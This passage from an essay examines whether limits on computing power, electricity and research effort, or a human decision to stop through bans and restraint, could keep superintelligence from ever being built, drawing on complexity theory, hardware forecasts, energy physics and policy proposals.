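Computing power, electricity and research effort are limited. Someone can therefore accept that physics allows a superintelligence, and that people can build things more capable than themselves, and still think that building a superintelligence will always take more resources than people can supply. Critics have argued for each of the three resources that it will run out before a superintelligence is built. If they are right about any one of the three, the third premise is false, whatever minds turn out to be.

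### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument of this kind, which they present as a proof. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, then argue that creating a machine with human-like or human-level thought is intractable, so nobody could do it in practice.

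They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, all free of errors. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something that a person did in it, *b*. A string of *n* binary digits describes the situation, and *D* is the probability distribution that the examples come from. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> is the smaller set that people might display in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia may use any method, including methods nobody has invented yet, to find a program *A* no longer than a fixed length *K*. She succeeds if, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), she finds one for which

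Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the chance that the program does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random from *D*. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by guessing. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might display five of them, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. Both *δ* and *ε* can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia therefore needs only a slight chance of finding a program slightly better than guesswork. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

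To show that it is intractable, they compare it with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are strings of *n* digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length is right with a probability above

1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−*c*</sup></sup>,

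where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For long strings this is practically coin-tossing. The task is to find out which of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that there isn't one.

The proof then goes as follows:

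1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings. Do all this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats coin-tossing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
5. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which is supposed to have none.

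A method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them when *n* is 100. One that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take 40,000 years to finish them. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI people make in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in loose tests but fails strict ones. They add that engineers can't avoid this problem by building one ability at a time, because a fast way of making the parts and joining them would be a fast way of making the whole.

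Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that *D* changes meaning during the argument. The problem description defines *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The second step relies on the wider meaning because the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behaviour. A method might therefore solve Dr Ingenia's problem by learning human behaviour very well, yet fail on those labels and leave Perfect-vs-Chance as hard as before.

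So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have edges and surfaces. Guerzhoy compares concluding from the proof that human behaviour can't be learned quickly to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its general type are. People have made a similar mistake with the no-free-lunch theorem, though that theorem concerns the average over all problems and this proof concerns the worst case.

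Guerzhoy also points out that the proof never uses any fact about people. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" would turn the proof into one that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while their theorem concerns how the computation needed grows as situations become more complex. They do say the problem may be solvable for very simple situations. But this answer doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, which is sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint. That task is easy to learn for pictures of any size, yet the substitution would "prove" that it is intractable too.

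Defenders of the proof could also reply that it covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that this restriction is significant. But those distributions still include data that no human would produce, such as labels from a cryptographic hash function. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains something just as hard to learn.

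Some human behaviour may be that hard. If a spy encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers, nobody can learn to predict the ciphertext from the messages alone. Guerzhoy doubts that such cases make an interesting learning problem. They also needn't stop an engineer from building a machine to do the spy's job, because the machine could use its own secret list instead of predicting her ciphertext.

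Children are a further difficulty for the theorem. They learn to behave like people from several years of limited and messy experience, so at least one method works. Evolution gave them what computer scientists call an inductive bias, meaning that their brains learn some things much more readily than others. But the theorem applies to every method, including those with a suitable bias, so if it covered human behaviour, it would imply that children could not learn it either.

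Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to learning to match human behaviour from samples of it. Dr Ingenia's program is judged on whether it does what a person might do, but a superintelligence would often do something better. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. The repaired proof would be a bigger problem for language models, which start by learning from human writing, though developers also train them on problems with checkable answers.

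Van Rooij and colleagues mainly attack the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They argue that anyone who claims this needs a method that provably finds such an AI in a realistic time. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims a guarantee, but people who claim only a reasonable possibility don't need a proof, just as a drug company doesn't have to prove that a medicine exists before looking for one. Like Lindemann's proof about squaring the circle, their theorem doesn't depend on pessimism about engineers, but it concerns a different problem from the one Van Rooij and colleagues describe.

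### Moving data around a chip

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for making large AI models run on modest hardware, makes a more practical case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He complains that people discuss superintelligence as if computation were abstract, when it takes place in physical objects with sizes and distances between them.

A processor has to fetch data before it can calculate with them. According to Dettmers, smaller transistors have made arithmetic take very few resources, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, so moving data ten times as far takes a hundred times as much. Processors keep the data they need most in small stores called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because they are further from the part that calculates. Memory now takes up nearly all the area of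 a chip. Engineers could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

Dettmers thinks the performance of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, stopped improving much relative to cost around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements. For example, they let chips calculate with less precise numbers, first with 8 binary digits instead of 16 and then with 4, so there is little precision left to remove. He expects the gains from arranging chips better within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

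The price of chips matters because of what Dettmers calls a general rule, that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips become ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same. If chips stop getting cheaper, a developer who spent $10 billion on the last step must spend $100 billion on the next and $1 trillion on the one after that. Dettmers concluded that AI had one or perhaps two more years of scaling left.

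Dan Fu, a computer scientist who writes low-level GPU software, disagreed in a post that his employer, Together AI, summarised in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025). According to the summary, developers often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity when training leading models, and the share is often below 10% when people use the finished models. Fu adds that existing models reflect older hardware, because clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely come into use. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

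Unused capacity is limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, less than one of the tenfold steps in the example. Some of that capacity may also be impossible to recover, since chips are often idle because they are waiting for data, as Dettmers describes. Fu's reply is a good reason to doubt that progress will stop within two years, but it offers little evidence about what happens after engineers have used up the spare capacity.

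Dettmers's short-term forecast has held up poorly so far. He wrote that Google's then-latest model might signal a plateau, and nine months later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest level. This doesn't clearly refute him, because the gain may have come more from better training methods than from larger computers, and he allowed for progress from research.

His essay also contains a section headed "AGI Will Never Happen", but the evidence for "never" is much weaker. Part of his argument depends on defining true AGI as able to do physical work as well, and he thinks data from the physical world are too expensive for robots to learn from. But a superintelligence only has to excel at intellectual work. He also thinks diminishing returns will prevent runaway self-improvement, but people could reach superintelligence slowly without it.

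Tim Dettmers does make one claim about permanent limits. In an earlier forum comment, he wrote that the brain's computation is many orders of magnitude denser than that of any classical computer people will ever be able to design. He argued that a silicon structure that dense would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. He may be right, but a machine can be larger than a brain.

Dettmers gives a reason to think that human intelligence is not the maximum. He argues that people are as intelligent as an animal can be, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply two larger brains. AI Impacts pointed out that machines don't share that limit.

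One reader objected in a comment that the essay ignores other kinds of hardware, such as memristors, which can store a value and calculate with it in the same place. Memristors might avoid much of the movement of data, though nobody has built a large AI system from them. Dettmers and Fu later debated their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where they also discussed a wider range of chips and alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Dettmers's essay describes the transformer as close to physically optimal. If so, it is close to optimal for moving data through existing chips, and it remains an open question what people could do with different ones.

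He thinks AI agents should already write more than 90% of code and text. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how he and his colleagues, five researchers with 32 GPUs, developed a cheap way to train such agents after more complicated methods failed. So he doesn't seem pessimistic about people or machines in general. But the training method is a small example of ingenuity making up for a shortage of hardware, and by writing "never" in his essay, he leaves little room for many more like it.

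### How much energy a thinking machine would need

Some people think that human-level AI will never arrive because of the hardware it would take, as *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post, observes. The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan put the argument in terms of electricity. In a preprint that they revised in 2023, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate the power that a superintelligence would need as

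*E*<sub>ASI</sub> = *E*<sub>brain</sub> × *f* × *G* × *s*.

*E*<sub>brain</sub> is the power a brain uses, which they put at 12 watts (other estimates are nearer 20). The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same thinking. *G* is the number of people whose combined ability the machine has to exceed, and *s* is its margin of superiority. They set *G* at 8 million, representing the people who plan and coordinate human affairs, and *s* at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With *f* at 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>, they get nearly 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> watts, tens of billions of times the generating capacity of the United States. If the machine has to outdo only one person, and a simplified model of a brain is a thousand times more efficient than a detailed one, they still get 10<sup>13</sup> watts, about eight times American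 capacity.

The estimate depends almost entirely on *f*, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts, and each second of their activity took more than eight hours to simulate. At the same power per neuron, simulating the 100 billion neurons that Stiefel and Coggan assign to a human brain would use 2.7 gigawatts, and the simulation would still run far too slowly.

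Their calculation then makes two errors. Eight hours is about 29,000 seconds, so the simulation was 29,000 times slower than life, but they multiply by 300,000. They also say 2.7 gigawatts is 900 million times a brain's power, but it is 225 million times the brain's 12 watts. With both figures corrected, *f* is about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>, roughly a fortieth of their value. Their optimistic case would need about 230 gigawatts. This is an enormous amount of power for one machine, but it is a fifth of American capacity, not eight times that capacity as they calculated.

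A larger problem is that *f* measures the resources needed to simulate a brain's biology, which aren't the same as those needed to think. A computer that simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator would use vastly more energy than the calculator does, but it could add the numbers directly with very little. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy a brain's structure, but they argue that it must do the same amount of computation, including much of the molecular activity inside each neuron. As with brain emulation, nobody knows which of those details matter.

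If a machine were as efficient as a brain, *f* would be 1, and their equation would give 288 megawatts for a superintelligence that outdid 8 million people threefold, which one power station could supply. Their "hard limit" applies to present semiconductor technology, and they say that superintelligence isn't impossible in principle. They suggest that engineers might achieve it with organic molecules that follow biological principles.

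Physics sets a much lower floor on the energy that computing needs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. A bit that might have been 0 or 1 has to end up as 0, so the memory has fewer possible states afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow this disorder simply to vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Twenty watts would therefore pay for at most

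20 / (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>

erasures a second. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid the limit, though Stiefel and Coggan doubt that these could run fast enough to be useful.

Using this figure requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Most estimates based on what neurons and their connections do fell between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>. He gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>, partly because Landauer's limit applies to brains too.

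If matching a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain's 20 watts would physically allow about 7 million bit erasures for each operation. An ordinary digital operation might erase a thousand bits, which is far below that limit. If it takes 10<sup>21</sup>, the limit would be only about seven erasures for each operation, and a conventional computer probably couldn't match a brain on 20 watts, though it could with more power.

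Silicon chips will reach their own efficiency limit well before they reach Landauer's. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that standard silicon chips could eventually do about 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule on 4-digit binary numbers, which would make them about 200 times as efficient as the processors of 2023. The table compares that limit with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-digit binary numbers, using 700 watts. The last column is for a machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person.

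| Operations a second to match one brain | Power with H100 chips | Power at the silicon limit | Same, 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith's "more likely than not") | 700 watts | 0.2 watts | 2 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 70 kilowatts | 21 watts | 210 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (less than a 10% chance of needing more) | 700 megawatts | 210 kilowatts | 2.1 gigawatts |

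Even the bottom row is feasible. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 210 kilowatts costs $21 an hour, which is less than many professionals earn, and two large nuclear reactors could supply 2.1 gigawatts. These figures are somewhat too favourable, because 4-digit numbers may be too coarse for some work and fetching data from separate memory chips also takes energy. If either problem raised energy use a hundredfold, the bottom right-hand figure would become 210 gigawatts and the machine would probably be unaffordable. The other two rows would still be manageable.

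The energy figures don't show that such a machine would think. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in thirty years. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twenty times as many to train GPT-4, which was well short of human-level AI. Either Carlsmith's estimate is too low or people don't yet know how to use computation as well as a brain does. The second explanation seems likely, since language models are trained on far more words than a child hears, and it would make research the scarcer resource.

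### Ideas that get harder to find

Research also takes more effort as the easy discoveries run out. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For about half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the rate of growth fell by nearly 7% a year. Across the whole American economy, it fell by about 5% a year.

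How much this threatens the third premise depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Suppose the project needs computing a thousand times as efficient as today's. That would take about 73 years if efficiency improved by 10% a year, and about 690 years at 1% a year. The slower rate would ruin anyone who had invested in the project, but it would still allow superintelligence to be built someday.

Steady gains are generous, however, if ideas keep getting harder to find. A simple model in the spirit of Bloom and colleagues is

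growth rate = *c* × *S* / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly progress gets harder. To keep growing at the same rate after *A* has risen a thousandfold, people need 1,000<sup>*β*</sup> times as many researchers. For Moore's law, *β* was about 0.2, because research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year while chips improved by about 35%. For the economy as a whole, it was about 3.

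If the number of researchers never grows, and *g* is the initial growth rate, the level of technology after *t* years is

(1 + *βgt*)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

times its starting level. With *β* at 0.2 and growth that starts at 35% a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 43 years, compared with 20 if growth didn't slow. With *β* at 3 and growth that starts at 2%, it takes about 17 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. This formula has no ceiling, so progress never stops. But nobody would call a machine feasible because people could finish it in 17 billion years, so very slow progress can amount to a denial even if it never quite ends.

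The first case is the better guide to computing because it comes from chips, but the future could be worse than the past, and the doublings will end. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* cites an industry roadmap that predicted transistors would keep shrinking only until about 2028. The commenter also mentions other ways to save energy, such as running chips more slowly or giving them more memory for each unit of arithmetic.

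A real limit on chip efficiency could also be too low for superintelligence. If superintelligence needed chips a thousand times as efficient as those of 2023, and silicon could reach only 200 times, no amount of work on silicon's efficiency would be enough. More electricity, better software or another material would have to make up the remaining factor of five. To conclude that superintelligence could never be built, a critic would have to show that all of these together fall short.

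In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites diminishing returns as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas will become scarcer as machines improve themselves, and that the slowest-improving part of the process will hold back the rest. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often led to only linear growth in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, by enough to outweigh these obstacles, and this must continue for a long time.

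These are strong objections to a sudden intelligence explosion, and they cast doubt on Chalmers's assumption that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine. They are weaker objections to slow progress. Each gain in chess engines took more computation than the last, but the engines still passed the world champion because available computation grew fast enough to keep up.

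Machines could also relieve the shortage of researchers without an explosion. A new scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a program that can do research takes minutes to copy. In the model, if *S* grows by a steady percentage each year, technology eventually grows by that percentage divided by *β*. With *β* at 3, research effort that grew by 30% a year would make technology grow by 10% a year, and a thousandfold improvement would take about 70 years instead of 17 billion. But effort would have to grow about a billionfold in that time, and the copies would need computers and electricity too.

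Suppose, pessimistically, that each equal step up in ability requires ten times as much computation. If the largest data centres grew from one gigawatt to 100, about a twelfth of American generating capacity, and chips reached the silicon limit, a 200-fold improvement, people would have 100 × 200 = 20,000 times as much computation. That would be enough for a little over four steps. If each step added 200 rating points in chess, four would add more than the gap between Carlsen and the best engines. Nobody knows how much a step would add to the ability to run a company or choose a research question. If a critic could show that it would add almost nothing, that would be a much better argument than the price of chips for thinking superintelligence could never be built.

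## Whether humanity would stop before building it

Harris assumes that people will keep improving their machines, but someone can accept the first three premises and still doubt this. People might stop because a catastrophe leaves nobody able to build a superintelligence, because nobody wants one enough to pay for it, or because humanity decides against building one (abstention).

### Catastrophe and collapse

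People would never build a superintelligence if they went extinct first. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) collects several estimates of that risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity dies out within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought its odds of surviving this century were no better than even. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an "existential disaster" below 25%, though that term also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He warns that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it, so the published estimates may be too high.

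We can't simply subtract these figures from the chance of superintelligence, because Bostrom lists superintelligent machines among the possible causes of disaster. If superintelligence accounts for 10 percentage points of a 30% risk, only the other 20 count against the fourth premise, and only if the disaster happens before anyone builds superintelligence.

A collapse that people survived would prevent superintelligence only if it were permanent. Bostrom notes that every past collapse was local, and he finds it hard to think of one that people could survive but never recover from. Suppose a pandemic killed 95% of the world's 8 billion people. The 400 million survivors would be about twice the world's population in the year 1. They would have less coal and oil within easy reach than the first industrial nations had, which might delay their recovery by centuries, but they would have libraries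 and plenty of scrap metal.

Civilisation could also keep rising and collapsing. Bostrom argues that this would require a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced society but too weak to kill everyone. If each cycle had even a 5% chance of ending in extinction or in a lasting recovery, the pattern would have about a 0.6% chance of continuing for 100 cycles. Extinction is therefore a much more serious reason to doubt the fourth premise than repeated collapse.

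### Whether anyone would want one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a conversation with David Chalmers that many kinds of AI are possible but not worth building (Brockman 2019, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*). He compared them to a bridge across the Atlantic, which people could build but won't, even in a thousand years, because it would be expensive and foolish. He wanted "smart tools", not "artificial colleagues" that take responsibility for decisions. He accepted that conscious AI is possible in principle, but predicted that "we're not going to see it", partly because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and the artificial ones would be less wonderful.

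That prediction is about conscious machines, but a superintelligence doesn't have to be conscious or a colleague. Chalmers described Dennett's vision as one in which a superintelligent AI might tell people how to get to Mars and leave them to act on the advice. Even if everyone shared Dennett's preference for tools, they might still want a superintelligent one.

Chalmers also doubted that people would be satisfied with machines that only give advice. Navigation software used to show drivers a route, and then Tesla added a button that lets the car follow it. He expected similar changes in finance and war, where people would be too slow to approve each decision. Dennett replied that people don't want machines with that much autonomy, and warned that if market pressures produce them anyway, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

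Developers can sell each improvement in AI as they make it, so they could reach superintelligence without any customer having asked for it. This makes the bridge a poor comparison, because half a bridge is worthless and someone would have to want the whole thing enough to pay for it in advance. Demand for better AI might still run out in some fields. For example, a firm whose software already does its accounts perfectly has no reason to buy a better version. But traders and armies pay to be better than their rivals, so they may want improvements for as long as their rivals keep improving.

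Bostrom gives a more general reason to expect people to develop whatever they can. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that as knowledge and instruments improve, even a neglected technology eventually becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

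Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if some important capability remained out of reach however long people tried to obtain it. It would also be false if an important capability could be obtained only through a technology that people could have developed but never did. Someone who expects humanity never to build superintelligence, despite being able to, expects this second case, so the conjecture alone gives them no reason to change their mind. The history of technology offers some support for the conjecture, but a list of inventions doesn't show how many possible ones people passed over.

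The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular devices. Nobody has built Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic, but it isn't a counterexample, because people can fly across in seven hours. For the same reason, the conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone will build superintelligence. People might instead use specialised AI tools to cure the diseases they would have wanted it to cure. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Hardin quotes, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and recommends controllable tools instead. He may be right, but companies might still build it, since they often build things that nobody needs.

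### What the calls for restraint ask for

Harari signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

The signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. Russell, who also signed, says in Hardin's press release that it is only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023.

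The better description depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio discusses what researchers must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to have a delay in mind. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe, and the prohibition would be permanent.

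In 2026 people inside the AI industry began asking for milder measures. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July, to ask the US government to work with other countries on tools for slowing AI development if necessary. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

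Campaigners for a prohibition wanted stronger action. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act before "another warning shot". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing in their speeches at the United Nations, but said that the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

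Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that by 1 December Amodei had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, but that safety experts thought it would still allow dangerous progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced stricter bills. Landes says in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process is running. They would also ban superintelligence indefinitely and set penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee when Landes wrote.

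| Proposal | Kind of restraint | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Means of slowing AI if necessary | Sets no stopping point |
| Sanders and Casar's limit on large training runs | Pause | A working federal review process |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Permanent ban | Repeal by a later Congress |

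Only a permanent ban directly conflicts with the fourth premise, and it would have to cover more than one country. A pause allows people to build a superintelligence later, and so does a conditional prohibition, unless nobody ever meets its conditions.

Berliner Zeitung explains why no company or country can easily stop alone. A company that falls behind loses customers, investors and staff to its competitors, and a country may lose power to its rivals. When Chalmers asked people at the US military academy at West Point whether to prevent superintelligence, they said no, because they preferred an American one to a Chinese one. The same competition could make everyone willing to stop if each could check that the others had stopped too. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving",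 but also urged the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable.

### Human cloning and nuclear weapons

Human reproductive cloning is probably the best example of people successfully refraining from a technology. In 1996 researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and in 2018 researchers in China announced that they had cloned monkeys. Many countries prohibit the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the three decades since Dolly, even though the technique has come closer to working in humans.

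The incentives for human cloning and for AI are very different, however. A cloned baby would take about twenty years to grow up and would give its country no advantage over others. Most couples who can't conceive have safer options, and the medical risks would fall on a particular mother and child, which makes the procedure easy to condemn. A more capable AI can earn money within weeks, and a government may fear that a rival will get it first.

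A single violation would also matter much less with cloning than with superintelligence. If a rogue clinic cloned a baby, other clinics could still refrain, but humanity would have failed to stop as soon as anyone built a superintelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists widely agreed that nobody should do this yet. A court sent him to prison, but the twins had already been born.

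Countries had far stronger incentives to build nuclear weapons. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that nobody has used one in war since 1945 and that only nine states have them. This is impressive restraint in using the weapons, but the fourth premise is about building. At the peak of the Cold War, the nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads. The first bomb is also a discouraging precedent. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, and later he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger. The American government responded by building a bomb as quickly as it could.

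### How long a ban would have to last

A ban with any constant risk of failure, however small, will almost certainly fail eventually. If a ban has a 90% chance of surviving each decade, it has about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of lasting a century and about a 4% chance (0.9<sup>30</sup>) of lasting three centuries. A much stronger ban, with a 99% chance of surviving each decade, would probably last three centuries but almost certainly not ten thousand years.

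For a ban to have a good chance of lasting forever, the risk has to fall, and it has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The ban's chance of lasting forever is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk falls more slowly, to half of 10% in the second decade, a third of 10% in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the ban will still fail eventually, because the sum of the risks grows without limit even as each decade's risk approaches zero.

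| Risk of failure in each decade | Chance of lasting 100 years | 300 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 4% | Practically zero |
| Always 1% | 90% | 74% | 0.004% |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 74% | 66% | 47% |
| 10%, halving every decade | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The record on cloning is too short to show how likely abstention is to last through a given decade. If the chance were 90% per decade, abstention would have a 73% chance of lasting three decades. At 70% per decade, it would still have a 34% chance.

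For superintelligence never to be built, a ban only has to last as long as humanity does, which makes it slightly more likely to succeed. If the ban has a constant 10% risk of failing each decade and humanity has a constant 1% risk of extinction each decade, the chance that the ban lasts until humanity's extinction is about 9%.

The risk of a ban failing may fall over time, because one that survives its first few decades may become a taboo, and inspectors may get better at enforcing it. Bostrom suggests that a stable political system with powerful surveillance could preserve its status quo for a very long time.

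More efficient computing could make a ban on superintelligence harder to enforce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments can control enriched uranium because it is scarce and hard to produce, but they couldn't have controlled glass. A ban on superintelligence could at first rely on the scarcity of advanced chips and large data centres. Nvidia's H100 chips, running at full speed, use about 2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Chips at the estimated efficiency limit for silicon, using lower-precision arithmetic, would use about 590, less than a typical American home uses in a month. Nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would need, but inspectors would find any given number much harder to detect on such efficient chips.

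Better technology would also increase the number of groups that could break the ban. If ten organisations were capable of breaking it, keeping the total risk at 10% a decade would require each to have no more than about a 1% chance of doing so. With 10,000 such organisations, the limit for each would be about 1 in 100,000.

Bostrom asks how enough people would come to oppose all technological development beyond some level, how they would enforce their decision everywhere, and how they would keep later generations from reversing it. He adds that enforcement, through means such as mind control or worldwide surveillance, might transform human life as much as the technology would have. He considers such a general halt much harder than giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research.

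Restraint already has some public support. Hardin reports that in the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because some of that 95% may be undecided. The poll also doesn't measure what later generations will want.

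A denier who accepts the first three premises with moderate confidence and relies entirely on the fourth has to be about 98% sure that people will stop before building superintelligence. Even a worldwide ban whose risk of failure halves every decade would have a 19% chance of failing at some point. The possibility that people will stop can be a good reason to lower one's estimate of the chance that superintelligence is ever built, but it isn't enough to justify a confident "never".

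### Whether expecting people to stop is pessimistic

Someone who expects extinction or permanent collapse is pessimistic about humanity's future but needn't doubt people's ability. A civilisation would need skilled biologists to destroy itself with engineered viruses.

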